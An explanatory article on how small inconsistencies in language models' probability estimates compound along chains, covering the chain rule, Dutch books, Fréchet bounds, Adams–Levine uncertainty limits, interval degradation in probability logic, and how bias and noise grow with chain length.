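# How small inconsistencies in probability estimates grow when AI systems chain them

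## What it means for a chain of probability estimates to be inconsistent

A probability estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a claim is to be true. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give such numbers on request, and some AI systems use one estimate to produce the next. LawZero, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, has proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) describes two ways its predictor can answer a question. It can estimate the answer directly, or it can estimate how likely each of several explanations is, estimate the answer under each one, and take the weighted average. If the estimates are consistent, both methods give the same number. With today's language models, the two results often differ slightly. A difference of one or two percentage points hardly matters for a single question,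 but it may matter a good deal once a system multiplies dozens of estimates or passes them through a long chain of reasoning.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

For a vaccine maker to meet a December delivery date, its trial must finish on time, the results must be good, the regulator must approve the vaccine and the factory must deliver. The claim that all four happen is a conjunction, a claim that joins others with "and". It can never be more probable than any one of its parts, because whenever all four happen, the trial has also finished on time.

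A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Imagine 100 equally likely ways the year could go. The trial finishes on time in 90 of them, and in 81 of those 90 the results are good as well. The probability of good results given a punctual trial is then 81/90, or 0.9. In general the probability of B given A, written P(B | A), equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), which De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, call the ratio formula. Multiply both sides by P(A) and the formula becomes a recipe for conjunctions: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Repeat the step for each further link and the result is the chain rule:

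P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × P(4 | 1, 2 and 3)

Every factor after the first is a full-history conditional, the probability of a link given that all earlier links hold.

*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) derives the same rule for tokens, the word fragments from which a language model builds text. The probability of a sentence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The model generates text from these conditional probabilities, so the probabilities it assigns to strings of text are always consistent. But the probabilities it writes in its answers may not be. A "0.9" in reply to one question and a "0.75" in reply to another can come from separate runs, and nothing in how the model generates text forces them to be consistent.

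A set of probability estimates is coherent if a single probability distribution can reproduce all of them. Otherwise it is inconsistent, or incoherent. A distribution divides a total of 1 among all possible outcomes, and a chain of four yes-or-no links has sixteen. The simplest test is whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. Older models often failed even this test. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) gave 100 such pairs to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and the sum was below 0.90 or above 1.10 for 59% of them.

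### Four links at 0.9

Suppose a model gives 0.9 for the punctual trial and 0.9 for each of the three full-history conditionals after it. These four numbers cannot conflict with one another, since any four values between 0 and 1 define a possible distribution. By the chain rule, they imply a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656 for the whole plan. Asked in a fresh conversation how likely it is that all four things happen, the model answers 0.75. No distribution fits all five numbers. The rules of probability require the direct answer to equal the product, and the difference between them, 0.75 − 0.656 = 0.094, is the residual.

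A bettor could profit from that gap if the model traded at prices set by its own estimates. With an estimate of 0.75, the model would pay $0.75 for a ticket worth $1 if the claim comes true. The bettor sells the model such a ticket on the whole plan, then bets $0.656 of the proceeds on the first link at the model's price. Each time she wins, she bets all her winnings on the next link, again at the model's price.

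| Bet on | She puts in | She holds if the link happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial on time | $0.656 | $0.729 |
| Good results, given the above | $0.729 | $0.81 |
| Approval, given the above | $0.81 | $0.90 |
| Delivery, given the above | $0.90 | $1.00 |

If all four events happen, she holds exactly the $1 she owes on the ticket. If any of them doesn't happen, she loses her rolling stake, but the ticket is worthless, so she owes nothing. Either way, she keeps $0.094.

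Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later used "incoherent" for degrees of belief that are open to it. It is a theorem that estimates allow a Dutch book if and only if they break the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* cautions that the loss is only potential, that an agent can refuse to bet, and that a bookmaker who took the other side of every bet would hand the agent a sure gain. So the argument does not prove that incoherence causes losses in practice, but it does show that the agent puts two prices on the same thing. For example, a clinic that books nurses only when delivery is at least 70% likely would book them if it asked the model directly, but not if it asked about each link in turn.

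### Wrong, uncertain, inconsistent

Inconsistency concerns how a model's estimates relate to each other, so it doesn't depend on whether the vaccine arrives. People easily confuse it with two other conditions.

Being uncertain means giving estimates well away from 0 and 1. Someone who assigns 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails for a fair coin is as uncertain as possible, and their estimates are both correct and coherent.

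Probability estimates can be consistent with each other and still be wrong about the world. Suppose a forecaster in a desert town, where it rains one day in a hundred, announces every morning a 0.9 chance of rain and a 0.1 chance of none. Her numbers sum to 1, so nobody can build a Dutch book against her. Her neighbours can still win money from her on most days, but they need to know the climate to do it, whereas the bettor in the vaccine example needed to know only the model's own numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a more extreme example, in which a person assigns 0.999 to the claim that this very sentence rules the universe and breaks no rule of probability. Coherence is to degrees of belief roughly what logical consistency is to plain beliefs, which can all be consistent and all be false. The desert forecaster lacks calibration, the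 match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If she were calibrated, it would rain on about nine in ten of the days to which she gives 0.9.

Incoherent estimates can also be nearly accurate. If a forecaster gives a fair coin a 0.50 probability of heads and a 0.51 probability of tails, the estimates are incoherent because they sum to 1.01, but neither is off by more than 0.01.

Still, a residual carries some information about error. If the true probability of the vaccine plan were 0.70, the direct answer would be too high by 0.05 and the product too low by 0.044. Whatever the true probability is, the sizes of the two errors sum to at least 0.094. Potash points out that a large residual proves that at least one of the two answers is well off, even when the truth is unknown. A residual of zero doesn't show that either answer is accurate, because both may be off by the same amount.

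### What counts as a chain

Whether the estimates in the vaccine example are inconsistent depends on what each 0.9 means. The same five numbers, four 0.9s and a 0.75, can be consistent in a different kind of chain.

| Kind of chain | Meaning of each 0.9 | Meaning of "error" | What four 0.9s imply for the whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate probabilities joined by "and" | Probability of the link, whatever happens to the others | The estimate differs from the link's own probability | Anything from 0.6 to 0.9 |
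| Full-history conditionals | Probability given that all earlier links hold | The estimate differs from the true conditional | Exactly 0.656 |
| Conditionals that look back one link | Probability given that the previous link holds | As above, plus whatever the missing history would have changed | 0.656 if older links make no difference; as much as 0.81 if they do |
| Reasoning trace | Share of steps that are correct | A step is false or does not follow | 0.656 for a trace without mistakes, if mistakes strike independently |

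Separate probabilities don't specify how the links depend on each other. The probability that the whole chain holds can be anywhere from 0.6, if the four failures all fall in different years, to 0.9, if they all fall in the same years. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, and an answer of 0.75 is coherent because it lies between them. Multiplying the four numbers would be a mistake here unless the links are independent.

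Conditionals that specify only the previous link are harder to interpret, because they resemble full-history conditionals and people multiply them in the same way. The product is correct only if, once the previous link is known to hold, the older ones make no further difference. Suppose that approved vaccines fail to reach patients only where the trial results had been poor, and that the regulator turns down good results only where the trial had run late. Then the later links never fail when all the earlier ones have held, and the whole plan has a probability of 0.81, the same as its first two links together. Since the plan's probability can be that high, the model's 0.75 is again coherent. Every estimate in this kind of chain can be exactly right and the product still wrong, because the questions left out the older links.

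A reasoning trace, the written steps that a model produces before its answer, need not contain any probabilities. Each step in a calculation or proof is right or wrong, so coherence does not apply to it. A figure such as 0.9 per step is a success rate that an observer has measured. Multiplying these rates does not reliably give the probability that the final answer is right, because a later step may correct an earlier mistake, or two mistakes may cancel. One mistake can also make the next more likely, which violates the assumption that the steps are independent.

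A result about one kind of chain is therefore weak evidence about another. A theorem on separate probabilities has to cover the worst possible dependence between links, while probabilities conditioned on the full history already account for the dependence. An experiment in which models get more answers wrong as their traces lengthen does not establish that their stated probabilities become less consistent with each other. A small average residual on linked probability questions is little evidence of how many steps in a proof are sound.

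### Three ways to measure the misfit

The residual is the easiest measure to compute, since it takes only two answers and a subtraction. Potash subtracts their log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. The vaccine example has a residual of about 0.45, compared with an average of roughly 0.1 for the two most coherent models in his October 2026 test. A single residual may be an accident of phrasing, so Potash asked some of his questions in three wordings. The part of the residual that changes with the wording is noise, which can be reduced by averaging several answers. Asking again does not remove the rest, which is persistent inconsistency.

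A residual compares two ways of calculating the same number, while a guaranteed betting profit can measure inconsistency among any number of estimates, however they are related. This measure requires a limit on the size of the bets, because otherwise the bettor could increase her profit indefinitely by betting more. De Bona and Staffel allow at most $1 on each bet. Under that limit, the largest guaranteed profit in the vaccine example is the $0.094 from the table of bets, the same as the residual.

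*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lets the bettor trade against an automated market whose prices respond to each trade, which changes how inconsistencies rank. Suppose two models each price a claim and its negation, one at 0.5 and 0.6 and the other at 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10, so with $1 bets both models lose ten cents. Under the paper's formula, the first model scores about 0.01 for inconsistency and the second nearly six times as much, because the second model's 0.01 is close to certainty and conflicts with its other answer.

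The third measure is the distance to the nearest coherent set, which is the smallest total change that would make the estimates fit together. In the vaccine example, the smallest change is to lower the direct answer from 0.75 to 0.656, a difference of 0.094. Raising all four links equally, to about 0.931, would also work, but those changes add up to 0.122. The smallest change isn't necessarily the right one, since 0.75 may have been the better estimate. It is not a coincidence that the profit equals the distance here. De Bona and Staffel report that for unconditional estimates, the largest sure loss with $1 bets always equals this distance, if the distance is measured by adding up the absolute changes. For conditional estimates, the two are equal if each change is weighted by the probability of its condition, so a bad estimate about an unlikely branch counts for less.

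Each of these measures requires a tolerance, the largest misfit one is willing to accept. Paleka and colleagues set theirs at a score of 0.01, which corresponds to giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. They use the same tolerance for conjunctions of two links and of three, but it may not suit a chain of thirty. If misfits simply add up, a fixed tolerance for the whole chain allows each of thirty links a thirtieth of it, and each of three hundred links a tenth of that.

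De Bona and Staffel prove that, by their measure, adding an estimate to a set never reduces the set's incoherence, but some value for the new estimate always leaves it unchanged. In their example, two people hold the same estimates, which have an incoherence of 0.1, and each adds one conditional estimate. The first person chooses 0.5, which leaves the incoherence at 0.1, while the second chooses 0.3, which raises it to 0.23. A language model that answers each question in a separate run cannot look up which value would add no incoherence. This raises the question of whether the inconsistency allowed at each link must shrink as links are added, and if so, how fast.

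## Mathematical limits on what a chain of likely premises guarantees

Even coherent probability estimates for the separate links confine the probability of the whole chain only to a range, as in the vaccine example. This range usually widens as the chain gets longer. Any answer inside the range is coherent, so a test for inconsistency can catch fewer answers when the range is wider.

### Claims joined by "and"

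In the vaccine example, each of the four links has a probability of 0.9, so each fails in 10 of 100 equally likely years. The plan fails in any year when at least one link fails. There are at most 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 such years, and fewer if two links fail in the same year. This is an instance of the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never greater than the sum of their chances.

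The lowest possible probability of a conjunction follows directly. If n claims have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the first is false with probability 1 − p₁, the second with probability 1 − p₂, and so on. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them is false is at most the sum of these numbers. Hence

P(all n hold) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] = (p₁ + … + pₙ) − (n − 1)

A probability can't be negative, so the floor is 0 whenever the right-hand side falls below 0. This floor is the lower Fréchet bound, and the upper Fréchet bound is the smallest of the n probabilities.

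For the vaccine plan, the formula gives limits of 0.6 and 0.9, and every value in between is also possible. If the four links all fail in different years, the plan succeeds in 60 years out of 100. If two of them share a single failing year, it succeeds in 61. More overlap raises the total further, up to 90 when all four links fail in the same years. Each link's own probability stays at 0.9 throughout.

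Gilio and Sanfilippo (2021), in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*, prove that no tighter bounds exist for logically independent claims, however many there are and even if some are conditional. Claims are logically independent when logic alone rules out no combination of true and false among them. When claims are logically related, the range can be narrower. For example, "approved by October" implies "approved by December", so the probability of both is the probability of the October claim.

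The floor drops quickly as a chain grows, even when every claim in it is very likely:

| Number of claims at 0.95 each | Lowest possible probability that all hold | Probability if the claims are independent | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

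If each claim has a probability of 0.95, the lowest possible probability that all of them are true falls by 0.05 with each added claim and reaches 0 at the twentieth. If the claims are independent, the joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities, which falls more slowly and never reaches 0. The highest possible joint probability stays at 0.95 however many claims are added. With twenty claims, therefore, only a joint estimate above 0.95 conflicts with the separate estimates.

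### Valid arguments with uncertain premises

The conclusion of a chain of reasoning is usually not just the conjunction of its premises. An argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) starts by asking how you should constrain your opinion of the conclusion when you see that an argument is valid and think its premises are true but aren't sure.

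Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, define a proposition's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. They begin with a theorem, proved by earlier writers, that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This again follows from the union bound, because the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the example of three premises with an uncertainty of 1/11 each, which allow the conclusion an uncertainty of up to 3/11. A fourth such premise raises the limit to 4/11, even if the argument was already valid without it.

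A second theorem shows that this worst case can occur if the premises are consistent and each one is essential, meaning that the conclusion no longer follows without it. There is then a probability distribution in which the conclusion's uncertainty equals the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If that sum exceeds 1, there is a distribution in which the conclusion's probability is 0.

Adams and Levine use this to derive a limit on an argument's length. If every premise is essential and has the same uncertainty ε, the argument guarantees its conclusion a probability above 0 only if it has fewer than about 1/ε premises. The guaranteed minimum reaches 0 at 20 premises when ε = 0.05, as in the table, and at 100 premises when ε = 0.01.

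Adams and Levine show that any two arguments with the same number of consistent, essential premises have the same worst case, however modest their conclusions. If a weak conclusion needs all twenty premises, its guaranteed minimum probability is no higher than that of the twenty premises joined by "and". In practice, a weak conclusion may still survive a false premise more easily than a strong one.

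Sometimes the conclusion's uncertainty must equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, which is the worst case. Suppose a laboratory has a spring batch and an autumn batch of vaccine. Someone is 6/7 sure that at least one batch is good, and 5/7 sure that it is not the case that the spring batch is good and the autumn batch bad. Together these premises imply that the autumn batch is good. The premises can't both be false, because the spring batch is bad if the first is false and good if the second is false. Their uncertainties of 1/7 and 2/7 therefore add up to an uncertainty of exactly 3/7 for the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same numbers for the general pattern, in which the conclusion has a probability of 4/7.

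### How redundancy raises the guarantee

The limit of 1/ε premises applies only if a single false premise can make the conclusion false. Adams and Levine observe that people who reason from many uncertain premises tend to draw conclusions that don't require every premise to be true. In their example, 629 of 1,000 people in a telephone survey say they are Democrats. Nobody would confidently conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, although that follows from the replies taken together. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats seems much safer, because it would still be true if a few replies were wrong.

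They then calculate how much safer such conclusions are, using 1,000 items of data of the form "person 1 is a Democrat", "person 2 is a Democrat" and so on, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. The conclusion that all 1,000 are Democrats has no guaranteed probability, because the uncertainties add up to 20 and any total above 1 removes the guarantee. The conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats has an uncertainty of at most 0.2, so its probability is at least 0.8.

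The 0.2 comes from the average number of false items. If each of 1,000 items has a 0.02 chance of being false, that average is 20. The claim that more than 900 items are true fails only if at least 100 are false. If that happened more than 20% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above 20. In general, if a conclusion fails only when at least k premises are false together, its uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, divided by k.

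The guarantee depends heavily on the amount of slack. If the 629 replies in the original survey also have an uncertainty of 0.02 each, about 12.6 of them are false on average, and "at least 600" fails only if 30 or more are. Dividing 12.6 by 30 gives an uncertainty of at most 0.42. The conclusion's guaranteed probability is therefore only 0.58, though it may have felt as safe as the one about 900 out of 1,000.

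A conclusion can also depend more on some premises than on others. Adams and Levine therefore give each premise a weight, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of premises that includes it and whose removal would leave the conclusion unsupported. A premise that is essential on its own has a weight of 1, each of two premises that back each other up has a weight of ½, and an irrelevant premise has a weight of 0. The conclusion's uncertainty is at most the weighted sum of the premises' uncertainties.

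The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the weights with premises p, q, r and s and the conclusion "p, and either q or r". The premises' uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. Adding all four limits the conclusion's uncertainty to at most 9/11, which is nearly useless. The conclusion doesn't depend on s, so leaving it out lowers the limit to 5/11. Since the conclusion needs only one of q and r, each counts for half, which lowers the limit to 3/11.

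More data do not always provide this kind of backup. Suppose someone ranks ten runners using a separate judgement about each of the 45 pairs, and each judgement has an uncertainty of 0.1. The guarantee depends only on the nine judgements about neighbours in the ranking. Each of these is essential because the other 36, even together, do not determine which of two neighbours is faster. The uncertainty of the ranking can therefore be as high as 0.9.

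The bound is a little better for identity. If 45 pairwise reports state that ten fingerprints all come from the same person, the conclusion is false only if at least one print comes from someone else, which would make at least nine of the reports false. The conclusion's uncertainty is therefore at most 4.5/9, or 0.5. That still seems far too high for 45 reports that all agree. Adams and Levine compare it with a calculation that assumes errors in the reports are independent and that, before any reports come in, every way of grouping the ten items is equally likely. Under those assumptions, the conclusion's uncertainty is no more than 0.02, even if each report is right only two times in three. They call such inferences "deceptively deductive". The conclusion follows logically from the premises, but almost all the confidence in it comes from an unstated assumption about how the errors are related.

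### Intervals that widen as premises are added

In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter (2014) study the whole interval of probabilities a conclusion can have, not just its lower bound, and how the interval's width changes as premises accumulate. They use "degradation" to mean that more premises tend to make the conclusion less precise.

Their central example generalises modus ponens, the inference from "E" and "if E then H" to "H". The premises are separate probabilities α₁ to αₙ for n pieces of evidence, together with β, the probability of the hypothesis H given that all n pieces hold. Write σ for the lowest possible probability that all the evidence holds, which is the Fréchet floor:

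σ = max(0, α₁ + … + αₙ − (n − 1))

The probability of H then lies between

βσ and βσ + 1 − σ

This follows from splitting the possibilities into those in which all the evidence holds and those in which some of it fails. In the first group, H has probability β. The premises don't constrain H in the second group, so H could always be false there, which gives the lower end of the interval, or always true, which gives the upper end. The interval is widest, at 1 − σ, when the second group is as large as possible.

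For instance, with three pieces of evidence at probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the floor σ is 0.65. If β is 0.8, the probability of H can lie anywhere in [0.52, 0.87]. Adding a fourth piece of evidence with probability 0.8 lowers σ to 0.45. If this evidence counts so strongly against H that β falls to 0.1, the interval becomes [0.045, 0.595], and its width grows from 0.35 to 0.55.

Wallmann and Kleiter call this weak degradation. The new interval is wider, but it has also shifted, and the shift may be more useful to a decision-maker than the lost precision. If β had stayed at 0.8, the new interval would have contained the old one, which they call strong degradation.

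Keeping the old premises alongside the new ones prevents the interval for H from widening, but the more specific evidence may then have no effect on the answer. In one of their examples, a single piece of evidence has probability 0.7 and H has probability β = 0.8 given that evidence, which puts the probability of H in [0.56, 0.86]. Replacing these premises with two pieces of evidence at 0.7 and 0.8, and a probability of 0.8 for H given both, widens the interval to [0.4, 0.9]. Using all the premises together gives [0.56, 0.86] again. An extra premise can only rule out probability distributions, so adding one never widens the interval, but here the new premises don't narrow it either.

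The intervals are even wider if nobody estimates β. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.9, and so does each of several pieces of evidence. Given one piece of evidence, the probability of the hypothesis is at least 0.89, and given four it is at least 0.83. Given nine, it can be anything from 0 to 1. It can be 0 because all nine pieces might be true together only 10% of the time, and the hypothesis might be false on exactly those occasions.

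Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, can instead narrow the interval if the new evidence is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. In one of Wallmann and Kleiter's examples, a hypothesis starts at 0.9, and two pieces of evidence that are almost certain whether or not it is true leave it between 0.898 and 0.899. A third piece, with a probability of 0.98 if the hypothesis is true and 0.001 if it is false, moves it to between 0.99988 and 0.99991. But as more pieces of evidence are added, none of them certain, the interval still eventually widens to [0, 1] unless something is known about how they depend on each other.

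### Chains of conditionals

Adams and Levine leave conditional premises out of their theorems, but they note that probabilities multiply in some of those cases, where uncertainties would otherwise add up. The difference can be large. Suppose the probability of frost tonight is 0.9, the probability that the road ices over given frost is 0.9, and the probability that the school closes given an icy road is 0.9. Call the three events A, B and C. Ice is at least as likely as frost and ice together, so

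P(B) ≥ P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.81

The same step gives P(C) ≥ P(B) × P(C | B) ≥ 0.729. The school may also close for other reasons, so P(C) can be as high as 0.919.

The argument extends to any number of links. If the first event has a probability of 0.95 and each of the next nineteen has a probability of 0.95 given the one before it, the last event has a probability of at least about 0.36. By contrast, twenty separate claims at 0.95 may be unable to all be true together. The product of the probabilities in a chain is a lower bound for the last event but not for the whole chain. The probability of frost, ice and closure together can be as low as 0.719, because the icy roads that leave the school open may all occur on frosty nights. As the vaccine example showed, the probability of the whole chain is fixed exactly when each event's probability is given conditional on all the earlier ones.

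The guarantee for C depends on having P(A), and it doesn't carry over to the probability of C given A. Suppose a zoo has 1,000 birds, and the only ones that can't fly are its 10 penguins. If an animal picked at random is a penguin, it is certainly a bird, and if it is a bird, it can fly with probability 0.99, but no penguin can fly. *The Logic of Conditionals* (Adams, 1965) warned that applying standard propositional logic to conditionals leads to fallacies. One of the most tempting is to go from "A makes B likely" and "B makes C likely" to "A makes C likely".

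Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2015) state in *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities* that P(C | A) can be anything from 0 to 1 even if P(B | A) and P(C | B) are both 1. This requires A to be so rare relative to B that it has probability 0, and their framework allows conditioning on such events. If A has positive probability, the same premises force P(C | A) to be 1. But if P(C | B) is even slightly below 1, P(C | A) can again be anything from 0 to 1 when A is rare enough relative to B.

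It is possible to calculate how rare is too rare. If A holds and C fails, then either B fails, or B holds and C fails. Therefore

P(not C | A) ≤ P(not B | A) + P(B and not C | A)

The last term equals P(A and B and not C) divided by P(A). Dropping A from the numerator can only make it larger, and P(B and not C) equals P(not C | B) × P(B). So

P(not C | A) ≤ P(not B | A) + P(not C | B) × P(B) / P(A)

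The bound multiplies the exception rate of the second conditional by P(B)/P(A). In the zoo, this ratio is 1,000/10, so a 1% exception rate gives an upper limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing. If A were a group of 500 of the birds, the ratio would be 2, and at least 98% of the group would be able to fly. Exceptions that are rare among all cases of B may therefore make up most of the cases of A.

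Gilio and colleagues obtain the same limit in another form, by adding one premise, the probability t that A holds given that A or B holds. With x for P(C | B) and y for P(B | A), the lowest possible value of P(C | A) is xy − (1 − x)(1 − t)/t, or 0 if that is negative. With both conditionals at 0.9, it changes as follows:

| Share of "A or B" cases in which A holds (t) | Lowest possible P(C given A) |
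| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0 |

*Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) lists extra premises that make the inference valid when the two conditionals are certain. One is that B makes A certain, and another is only that t is above 0. When the conditionals are merely likely, as a model's usually are, the size of t matters. Asking for P(C | A and B) instead of P(C | B) removes the problem, because P(C | A) is at least P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). In the zoo example, the second factor is the probability that a penguin, which is a bird, can fly, so the exception is explicit.

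Some conditional estimates don't form a chain. Suppose a backup plant delivers in 90% of floods and the army delivers in 90% of strikes. *Quasi Conjunction, Quasi Disjunction, T-norms and T-conorms* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2013) shows that the Fréchet floor still applies, so when at least one of these emergencies occurs, the probability that no promised backup fails is at least 0.8. But it can be as high as 0.947, which is more than either estimate. This happens if there are 10 floods and 10 strikes, one flood coincides with one strike, and both backups fail only on that occasion. Each backup then fails one time in ten, but no promised backup fails in 18 of the 19 emergencies. Applying the usual ceiling of 0.9 would flag this coherent answer as incoherent.

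### Worst cases and independence

All these results limit which answers are coherent, but they don't predict which answers a model will give. A model that assigns 0.95 to each of ten claims might put their conjunction at 0.60 every time, or at 0.50 in one run and 0.95 in the next. Each of those answers is coherent with the ten claims, though 0.50 and 0.95 are not coherent with each other. Any answer outside the bounds is incoherent, but only measurements can show how often models give such answers.

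The worst cases are arguably unrealistic. Four links at 0.9 reach the floor of 0.6 only if the failure of any one guarantees the success of the other three. Adams and Levine accept that their worst cases involve this kind of extreme dependence. When people list premises, they usually have in mind pieces of information acquired separately, and an error in one needn't cast doubt on the rest. If the errors are independent, the conclusion can be considerably less uncertain than in the worst case. For example, if three claims each have an uncertainty of 0.1, the conclusion that at least two are true has an uncertainty of at most 0.15, but only 0.028 if the errors are independent.

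The objection hardly matters for short chains of nearly certain claims. Four claims at 0.99 have a floor of 0.96, and their product, assuming independence, is 0.961. The gap between the floor and the product becomes large only when the claims' combined uncertainty is substantial. It is 0.10 for ten claims at 0.95 and 0.36 for twenty.

In those longer chains, assuming independence adds many assumptions about the world that the separate probabilities don't contain and that can be false. Four yes-or-no claims have sixteen joint outcomes whose probabilities must sum to 1, so specifying them all takes fifteen numbers. The four separate estimates provide four of these. Independence provides the other eleven by requiring the probability that any two, any three or all four claims are true to equal the product of their separate probabilities. For twenty claims, it provides more than a million.

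Independence assumptions are false, for example, when claims compete. If twenty evenly matched runners enter a race with exactly one winner, each has a 0.95 probability of losing. They can't all lose, so the correct probability that they do is the table's floor of 0, and the independent product of 0.36 is far too high. This is a small version of what philosophers call the lottery paradox.

Perhaps more often, claims share a source. Suppose twenty claims come from one laboratory report whose samples have a 5% chance of being contaminated. If contamination would make all twenty claims false and nothing else can go wrong, the probability that they are all true is 0.95. Multiplying their individual probabilities would again give 0.36, which is far too low in this case.

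Shared errors have the opposite effect on conclusions that rely on redundancy. If the three claims with an uncertainty of 0.1 are always false together, the conclusion that at least two are true fails 10% of the time, compared with 2.8% if their errors were independent. The survey's worst case is also plausible. Suppose ten interviewers each question 100 people, and there is a 20% chance that one interviewer, equally likely to be any of the ten, recorded all 100 as Democrats when none were. Each reply then has an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, exactly as Adams and Levine assume, and the claim that more than 900 are Democrats is false 20% of the time. If the errors were independent, 100 false replies would be about 18 standard deviations above the average of 20, which is practically impossible.

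Assuming independence can therefore make the joint probability too high or too low, and the separate estimates cannot be used to tell which. Wallmann and Kleiter regard independence as a strong assumption that people often cannot justify. They report that the intervals still widen under a weaker assumption, exchangeability, in which the order of the events does not affect their joint probability. Multiplying full-history conditionals requires neither assumption, so the accuracy of the product depends only on the accuracy of each conditional.

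## Calculating how a small error spreads along a chain

In practice, most estimates of a step's probability given all the steps before it are slightly off. Whether these errors grow along a chain depends on whether they are in the same direction and on how each estimate affects the next.

### Links that are all slightly too high

Suppose each link in a chain has a true probability of 0.90 given the links before it, and a model estimates each at 0.92.

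| Links | True product | Product of the model's estimates | Gap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.920 | 0.020 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.069 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.434 | 0.086 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.189 | 0.067 | 1.55 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 3.00 |

The model's answer gets steadily worse when measured by its ratio to the true product. Each link multiplies that ratio by 0.92/0.90, or about 1.022, so it doubles roughly every 32 links. The gap between the two equals the true product times (ratio − 1). It peaks at eleven links and then shrinks because both answers approach 0.

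Whether the difference or the ratio between the true probability and the model's matters more depends on what the estimate is for. The difference matters to the clinic, which books nurses only when delivery is at least 70% likely. With four links, the true probability is 0.656 and the model's is 0.716, so the clinic books nurses when it shouldn't. With fifty links, both probabilities are so far below 70% that the error doesn't affect the decision. The ratio matters to an insurer covering a golf club's $1 million prize for sinking fifty putts in a row. The expected payout is about $5,200, but an insurer who relies on the model would estimate about $15,500, which is about three times as much, even though the two probabilities differ by only 0.010.

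The gap is largest when the true product has fallen to about a third, and the size of this peak depends on the ratio of the bias to each link's probability of failing. If each link has a true probability of 0.99 and the model estimates 0.992, the gap doesn't peak until 111 links, where it reaches 0.082. That is nearly the same peak as before, because in both cases the model underestimates each link's chance of failure by a fifth.

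On the log-odds scale that Potash uses for residuals, the two products in the table are 0.25 apart at one link, 0.36 at ten and 1.11 at fifty. The fifty-link answer would score better than the ten-link one if a test subtracted probabilities, but much worse if it subtracted log-odds.

The errors so far make the model inaccurate, but it is inconsistent only if its direct answer for the whole chain differs from the product of its link estimates. If its direct answer for ten links were an accurate 0.349, the residual would be 0.086. A model that added 0.02 to every answer, including the direct one, would also be inconsistent, because its direct answer would be 0.369 and its product 0.434, a residual of about 0.066.

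### Errors that vary at random

Random errors partly cancel. Paleka and colleagues describe an election model that puts a candidate at 48% in one run and 50% in another, and they don't consider this a reason to discard the model. To see how such noise affects a product, suppose a model estimates each link by simulating 225 ways events could go and reporting the share in which the link holds. For a link with probability p, the estimate has a standard deviation, or typical distance from the true value, of σ√(p(1−p)), where σ is 1 divided by the square root of the number of samples. With 225 samples, σ is 1/15, so the estimate for a link at 0.9 is typically off by 0.02, the same as the bias in the table.

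When errors are small, the relative error of a product is roughly the sum of the relative errors of its factors. If the errors are independent, their variances, the squares of their standard deviations, add up. Dividing σ²p(1−p) by p² gives each link's contribution, σ²(1−p)/p. If P is the true product, then

standard deviation of the product ≈ σP√(Σ(1−p)/p)

where Σ means the sum over all links. If all n links are equally likely, the sum is n times the same number, so the relative error grows as √n. With links at 0.9, it is about 5% for five links, 7% for ten and 16% for fifty. A shared bias of the same size makes the fifty-link answer 200% too high.

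A small bias therefore overtakes larger noise as a chain lengthens. With noise of 0.02 and a shared bias of 0.005 per link, the two contribute equally at 16 links, and the bias dominates in longer chains. Averaging four estimates of each link halves the noise but leaves the bias unchanged, so the bias then dominates beyond four links.

Unlikely links contribute most of the variance. The term (1−p)/p is about 0.11 for a link at 0.9 and 9 for a link at 0.1, so one link at 0.1 adds as much variance as 81 links at 0.9. If a chain has one unlikely link, estimating the others more carefully reduces the total variance very little.

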